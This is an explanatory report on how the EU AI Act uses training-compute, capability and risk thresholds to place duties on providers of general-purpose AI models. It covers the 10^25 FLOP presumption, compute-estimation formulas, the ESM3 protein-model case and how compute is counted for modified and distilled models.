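# Capability, Compute and Risk Thresholds in AI Regulation, and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

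## What is a regulatory threshold for AI models?

A regulatory threshold for AI models is a measurable line above which the company developing a model has extra legal duties. The developer must typically notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents, while developers of models below the line have few duties or none. Governments have mostly set these thresholds in terms of training compute, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, whose strictest duties for models generally begin at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros.

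Thresholds limit the number of models that regulators must examine closely. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company's computers, specialists have to test it at length and then debate what the results mean. No regulator has the staff to do that for every model, and most models could not cause large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore recommend a compute threshold as an "initial filter". This filter excludes models below the threshold with almost no effort. Models above it get a slower examination, whose results determine which safeguards the developer needs. A model that exceeds the threshold warrants examination but is not necessarily dangerous.

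Regulators in other fields work the same way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full study only if it does. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", and leaves the member states to define that number. They have chosen different numbers, which shows that a threshold can depend heavily on judgement even when it looks objective.

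Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A low one catches harmless models, which wastes the time of their developers and the regulator, and a high one may miss a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. A rough count of operations can justify requiring developers to notify the regulator and test the model. It can also justify a few precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, provided the developer may relax them if the tests find nothing. On its own, however, it is a poor basis for requiring a company to withhold a product.

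### Four kinds of trigger

Legislators can measure four main things: the compute that went into a model, the model's capabilities, the harm it is likely to cause, and the size of its developer or audience.

Compute thresholds are the simplest. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, because it has to budget for the chips. An outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out those chips, can check the figure without seeing how the model works. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the method as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

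A capability threshold depends on what a model can be shown to do. Article 51 of the AI Act sets one by applying stricter duties to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the Act's 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Capability is closer than compute to what regulators worry about, but developers must build a model before anyone can test it, and testing is expensive. A developer might also game the threshold by lowering a model's score on one test while leaving its real abilities more or less intact.

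Risk thresholds are based on the expected harm itself. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A hypothetical pure risk threshold might apply once a model raised the yearly chance of an attack killing a thousand people by more than one in ten thousand. Estimating that increase would require knowing not only about the model but also how many people want to carry out the attack, how skilled they are, and how well the potential victims can defend themselves. The AI Act has no threshold this exact. Its closest equivalent is a procedure, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that lets a provider whose model has exceeded the compute threshold argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

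Size is the oldest kind of trigger, and applying it requires no knowledge of AI. A law can apply to companies above a certain revenue, or to services above a certain number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The argument for counting users is that a fault in a widely used product reaches more people. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, when it is too late to require precautions during training. Under the AI Act, the number of users is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when it decides whether to place a model under the stricter duties.

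The four overlap in practice. Compute costs money, so a compute threshold is also a rough test of a developer's size. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They called the assumed rental price optimistic, and they left out salaries and experiments before the final run. Costs this high keep most university groups and small start-ups below the threshold, though this effect weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler accept that estimates of capability and risk track danger more closely than compute does. They still prefer compute as the first filter, because that filter has to work early and cheaply, and would use the better measures afterwards.

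### Training compute and how to approximate it

An AI model covered by these laws is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training means running the model on a large amount of data and adjusting the parameters a little at a time to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

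Training compute is the total number of these steps over the whole training run. It is easily confused with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore occupy more than 50,000 of these chips for a week at full speed. A real run would take more chips or more time, because chips never stay at full speed throughout training.

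For many language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document on how the Commission reads this part of the AI Act. The Commission recommends it only for some large "dense" models based on the transformer, the design behind most language models. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent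 models use only a fraction of theirs on each token, and for those the unadjusted formula overestimates training compute.

The formula also shows why regulators like this measure. A developer can improve a model by making it larger or by training it on more text, and compute combines both in one number. A limit on size alone would miss a small model trained on a very large amount of text. In its Guidelines, the European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable approach "at present" and promises to keep looking for alternatives.

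### Whom the AI Act's model rules concern

Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products and services, according to their use, without reference to compute. The European Commission describes four levels of risk on its *AI Act* page: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, and two lower levels with light duties or none. This scheme does not suit a model that one customer builds into a recruitment tool and another into a spam filter. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different products. Researchers often call them foundation models.

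The main duties in that chapter fall on the provider. This is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app, so a developer in California or Beijing becomes a provider as soon as it offers its model in the EU. A downstream provider is a company that builds a model into its own AI system, such as a firm selling a legal research assistant that runs on somebody else's model. One company can be both, as when a developer puts its own model into its own chatbot.

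The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has sole authority over these providers, while national authorities share enforcement of the rest of the Act. Downstream providers can lodge a formal complaint against a provider they believe has broken the rules.

### Two levels of duty

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, so a developer first has to know whether its model is one. The European Commission considered listing the abilities that would qualify a model but decided this wasn't feasible. Its Guidelines instead use another, much lower compute threshold. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech would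 exceed it but still fall outside the rules, because it does only one thing.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has basic documentation duties. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give downstream providers enough information about what the model can and cannot do for them to meet their own legal duties. Finally, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information about its use.

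Stricter duties also apply to a smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models or whose impact is equivalent. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to such capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on the model. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks these providers must address. The main duties are in *Article 55*, which requires providers to evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption.

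| Duty of the provider | General-purpose AI model | Open-source general-purpose AI model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
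| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

This division matches Heim and Koessler's advice to keep most AI rules independent of compute. Copyright can be infringed as easily with a small model as with a large one, so it makes sense for the copyright duties to apply to both.

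The duties are worded broadly. For example, providers must use testing methods "reflecting the state of the art" and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted, turns such phrases into specific measures. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough. More than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed by the time the European Audiovisual Observatory published *Early application of the AI Act*.

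### How the rules came into force

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose AI. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people outside the field had heard of it at the time. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which quickly reached a reported 100 million users. The draft Act was organised around the uses of AI, but ChatGPT had no particular use, so legislators added the category of general-purpose models during 2023. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, the member states approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

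The parts of the AI Act apply from different dates. The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delayed the fines by a year. During that year, the duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. It offered to work with companies that had signed the Code, and to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

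That period ended on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models.

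A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, so two nearly identical models released a few weeks apart in the summer of 2025 can have deadlines two years apart.

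## Which models does the EU AI Act treat as posing systemic risk?

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply only to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. These duties do not cover a model that fails the definition of general-purpose, however dangerous it is, which matters most for AI models built for biology.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into other systems. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping until they reach the market. The Act defines neither "generality" nor the number of tasks that make up a wide range, so a company with a borderline model cannot tell from the text alone whether it qualifies.

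The Commission set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP to fill this gap. It started from recital 98, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission converted this into a compute figure so that developers would have a single number to check. By the 6 × P × D formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

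The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft Guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

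The other half of the criterion is the kind of output, mainly language. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Computer code counts as text. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission included them because they can produce almost any visual content a user describes.

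A narrow model, such as a speech transcriber, falls outside the rules even if it meets the criterion. In exceptional cases, a model that doesn't meet the criterion still counts as general-purpose because it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

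The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. Article 51 calls for evaluation with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but the Commission has not yet specified any. In practice, classification relies mostly on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise. The presumption uses training compute because, according to *Recital 111*, it was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force.

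A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also have high-impact capabilities. Suppose a developer matches the best models using only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On the wording of Article 51, the model has systemic risk from that moment, and the provider has all the corresponding duties. But the Commission writes in its Guidelines that, until it adopts further benchmarks, only compute triggers the duty to notify. (Someone who uses enough compute to modify another company's high-impact model can also trigger it.) The developer would therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities.

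### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can close that gap by designating a model itself. It must have regard to the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
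- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex sets a number for only one of these criteria. The law presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 business users established in the EU have registered for access to a model. Reaching that figure satisfies one criterion but does not by itself classify the model, because the Commission has to make an overall assessment, for which the annex gives no weights. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study on this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

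The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The Commission may also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it. When the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties apply only once the provider learns of the decision.

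### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule that the AI Act empowers it to adopt without a new vote on the whole Act. Under Article 51(3), which is worded almost as a duty, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. But if the aim is to cover only the leading models, and those keep using more compute, the threshold should rise.

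Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and that the Commission would brief the member states that September. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and combining this with a way for providers to rebut the classification.

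An internal Commission document from early 2026 tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the compute threshold for that year and put off further work on the qualitative criteria for designation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text of Article 51 still had the original figure on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendment of the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

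### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn in advance, because the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a large training run starts. A company planning a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify at that stage, before the model exists. A company that expects to stay below the threshold need not notify, but it must track its compute during training and throughout the model's life, because later training can push the total over. The next section covers what goes into the total. This early duty to notify is in tension with Article 3's exclusion of research models, and neither the Act nor the Guidelines fully resolves the tension.

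The notification itself is short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at it.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. For example, a company might have used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient run that produced a mediocre model. To support this argument, a provider would submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, the data and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This becomes harder the further the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

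A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. For example, a provider cannot avoid classification by showing that its model refuses every request for help with weapons, though it can count those refusals towards its duty to reduce risk.

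The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear the provider's response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can still later designate the model as posing systemic risk under the Annex XIII criteria.

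Under Article 52, a provider can also ask the Commission to reassess a designated model once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure covers only models designated on the Annex XIII criteria. Providers of models classified because of their compute have no equivalent procedure, even if newer models are far more capable. The Commission must publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

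### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's chemical sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, the model fills in what is missing. Researchers can use this to design vaccines and treatments, but the worry is that somebody else could use it to design a more dangerous pathogen. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the Act's stricter duties should cover ESM3, but concludes that they probably do not at present.

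Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and nobody has measured the effect. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger. Their evidence supports requiring the developer to assess the risk, as the Act's duties would, better than it supports any firm estimate of its size.

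The legal argument starts from the protein model's training compute, given as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a tenth of what would trigger the presumption, so the model would count as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII gives some support for designation, since it mentions biological sequences by name and refers to the state of the art "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission could compare a protein model with other protein models instead of with the best chatbots. Recital 110 also lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks.

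But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model, so ESM3 must first meet the definition in Article 3. It clearly meets one part of the definition, because other software can build on its predictions. It is much less clear whether ESM3 has "significant generality". In its favour, it predicts structures, generates new sequences, annotates functions and performs several other tasks, and even its smallest version exceeds the billion parameters in recital 98. But all of these tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether breadth within one science is enough. The typical examples in recital 99 are also models that produce text, audio, images or video.

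The Guidelines suggest, though not conclusively, that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. ESM3 does not generate human language, but the Commission allows that a model which fails the language criterion may still be general-purpose. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one trained specifically to model weather or physical systems, but it excludes that model on the condition that it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is weaker evidence for the opposite view than it first seems. A language model can also read and write DNA sequences, so the mention would make sense even if every general-purpose model had to handle language.

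The compute figure also doesn't match the model it is attributed to. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and give its training data as 771 billion tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size, less than a hundredth of their figure. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, far better. This weakens their case for the model that matters most, because the small model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, would fall well short of even the 10^23 threshold. The largest version passes that threshold, but users can reach it only through EvolutionaryScale's service, which screens requests.

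Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 immediately, preferably while revising the Guidelines to cover models that are versatile within a single field. It could do both without new legislation, because the Guidelines are not binding. The provider could then challenge the designation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide what "generality" means. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models, whether or not they are general-purpose, would be more secure but much slower. They also propose adding biological models to the EU's export controls, though this would not stop misuse inside the EU.

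### Does the definition of systemic risk fit the test?

A model like ESM3 might pose a serious risk and still fall outside the rules. Legal scholars have made the related criticism that the Act's definition of systemic risk and its test for classifying models seem to describe different things.

Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities appear to be enough for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. But the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 also requires a risk "specific to" those capabilities, with a significant and far-reaching effect on the EU market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Commission should have to establish both the capabilities and the risk. Otherwise, a leading model would be classified as posing systemic risk even if it had near-perfect safeguards.

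The wording of Article 52 gives Hacker and colleagues some support. It allows a provider to show that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, which would be pointless if having such capabilities were the same as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 supports the opposite reading, since it treats crossing the compute threshold as grounds for presuming systemic risk, not just high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not appear to have replied to Hacker and colleagues. But its Guidelines, which predate their criticism, do not count safeguards, so the Commission would still find systemic risk in the model they offer as a counterexample. That position is defensible because safeguards can fail or be removed, and the duties exist to make providers keep checking them.

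The word "specific" causes more trouble. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- The *kind* of risk must be new to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if a new model gave attackers much more of it than older ones did.
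- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them. This would bring in widespread discrimination and false statements.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the last of these but conclude that the Act supports the one based on level, which fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. Strangely, a harm that old and new models cause equally does not count as systemic, however severe it is. Their example is sexualised deepfakes, which people have made in large numbers with image models that were far from the most advanced.

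The same difficulty arises with a widely used model that has no high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the number of users, and recital 111 treats a large market impact through reach as a separate ground for classification. Yet it is hard to see how any of this model's risks could be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". As new models raise the standard for "most advanced", an older model could lose its classification even though it is as widely used and as risky as before. The Commission agrees that the standard moves. For models above 10^25 FLOP, the problem is probably smaller than they suggest, because the presumption does not expire and Article 52 gives providers no procedure for having it lifted because a model is old. The problem would become more serious if the Commission raised the threshold.

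Their last objection is to the requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the EU market. A narrow reading could exclude damage to democracy or the environment that has no obvious economic effect. They favour a broader reading, in which the market includes the fundamental rights that EU law builds into it. This reading is plausible because the definition itself mentions harmful effects on those rights.

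To fix these problems, they would have the Act define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models, and then state separately which models carry the extra duties. That second rule could use compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Legislators would choose the limit for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or concentrating the regulator's effort, and would no longer have to imply that models below it are harmless. This would make the law's stated reasons more honest, but someone would still have to decide where to set the limit, and the change would not necessarily bring in any more models.

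## How is a model's training compute counted?

Providers calculate their own training compute. Article 51 refers only to the "cumulative" amount, and recital 111 adds that this includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". An annex to the European Commission's Guidelines gives the details. It settles most ordinary cases but leaves room for dispute when a developer builds one model from another.

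### What goes into the total

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the compute, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning an AI model generated it. The compute used for both stages and for generating synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold. The Commission generally wants providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

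A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the best ten without generating the rest. The same reasoning should apply to a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the better attempts are rewarded, although the Commission does not discuss those attempts specifically.

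Under the Commission's annex, providers may leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
- evaluating the model or probing it for weaknesses, which does not make it more capable;
- experiments that only taught the developers something, such as research into more efficient training or a failed attempt at synthetic data;
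- training a larger model from which the new one learns (a technique called distillation);
- training auxiliary models, such as a "reward model" that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations because storing the first results would take too much memory.

Most of these exclusions are easy to defend. For example, a discovery about efficient training may benefit every model a company makes afterwards, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute used to make it among those models. The exclusion for public data is stranger, because a developer that publishes its own synthetic dataset apparently no longer has to count the compute used to generate it, even though publishing the data doesn't change its effect on the model.

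Because compute is totalled per model, a provider also has to know which versions count as the same model. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model, and everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. A company that releases three updates from one pre-training run therefore has one model with one running total. Counting work done after release is in tension with recital 111, which mentions only activities "prior to deployment", but it fits the provider's duty to keep tracking compute after release.

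For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the count covers only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but not towards the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model.

### Two methods of estimation

A provider may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It should document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission describes two methods, one of which starts from the chips:

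C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds, on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had to assume the utilisation. If the chips had averaged 35% of their peak speed instead, the total would have been 30% lower. A provider with good records of its own training run can avoid most of this uncertainty.

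The other method starts from the model's architecture:

C = number of passes × operations per pass

A pass here means one run forwards and back through the model. For large dense language models, this simplifies to the 6 × P × D formula. The general version is more useful for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. For example, a model might have 600 billion parameters, use 40 billion of them on each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters in the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, while counting only those used on each token gives about 3.6 × 10^24, well below it.

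The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Developers often train with less precise numbers because chips process them faster, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations counted. A provider using the chip-based method must therefore enter the chip's peak speed for the number format it used, or its estimate will be wrong.

The 30% margin makes little difference for most models, but near the threshold it can determine whether a model is above or below it. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 might have used 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission does not explain what a provider should do when the margin includes the threshold.

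### An example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. It had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the shortcut applies:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, and the true figure would still be 2.7 × 10^25 if the estimate were 30% too high. The calculation covers only pre-training. Including fine-tuning and synthetic data would raise the total, so the model would still be above the threshold.

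The Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, at 989 trillion FLOP per second. By the chip-based formula, 16,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation would take about 70 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

### When does modifying a model make a company its provider?

Anyone who downloads Llama's parameters can train the model further. The AI Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission considers it a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator of such a change, with the threshold set at more than a third of the original model's training compute.

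A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of that. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

The Commission assesses case by case who is modifying a model. An important factor may be who controls the model's parameters, as a customer can often fine-tune a model through the original developer's online service without holding them. If the original provider modifies the model, or someone does so on its behalf, the one-third test does not apply, because the result is still the same model.

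Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission changed its position on several points between the consultation paper and the final Guidelines. The AI Office had proposed a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final rule treats modifiers of large and small models alike, but the fixed limit would not have, because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. Someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have reached the limit after about 1.2 billion tokens, while someone modifying a billion-parameter model could have used 500 billion.

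If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. That limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. For Llama, this fallback would be only about a quarter of the usual limit. The fallback is stricter whenever the original model's compute exceeded the relevant threshold, so modifiers have a good reason to find out the real figure.

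A company that becomes a provider in this way has lighter duties than the original developer. It only has to document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the risk duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

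The one-third rule can leave a model above 10^25 FLOP with nobody clearly responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the original provider never crossed the threshold, and the modifier used 31% of the original compute, which is below one third. If the modifier had used 3 × 10^24, it would probably have become a provider. Its total would apparently have been 1.1 × 10^25, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters a developer builds on. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the modifier in the first case as a provider if the model had changed significantly.

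### Distillation, merging and reuse

Counting the compute used to train a model from scratch mostly requires good records. When a developer transfers abilities from an earlier model, someone must also decide how much of the earlier model's compute to include, and that decision can change the total by a large factor.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public. If a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them, generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Training the student takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The student's total is then about 8.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold, even though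 its teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 to train. If the developer had generated ten trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, the total would have been about 8.1 × 10^24, because the compute used to generate the discarded text also counts.

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's compute. One practical argument is that the teacher often belongs to another company, which may not have disclosed that figure. But the exclusion also applies when a company distils its own model, whose compute it knows.

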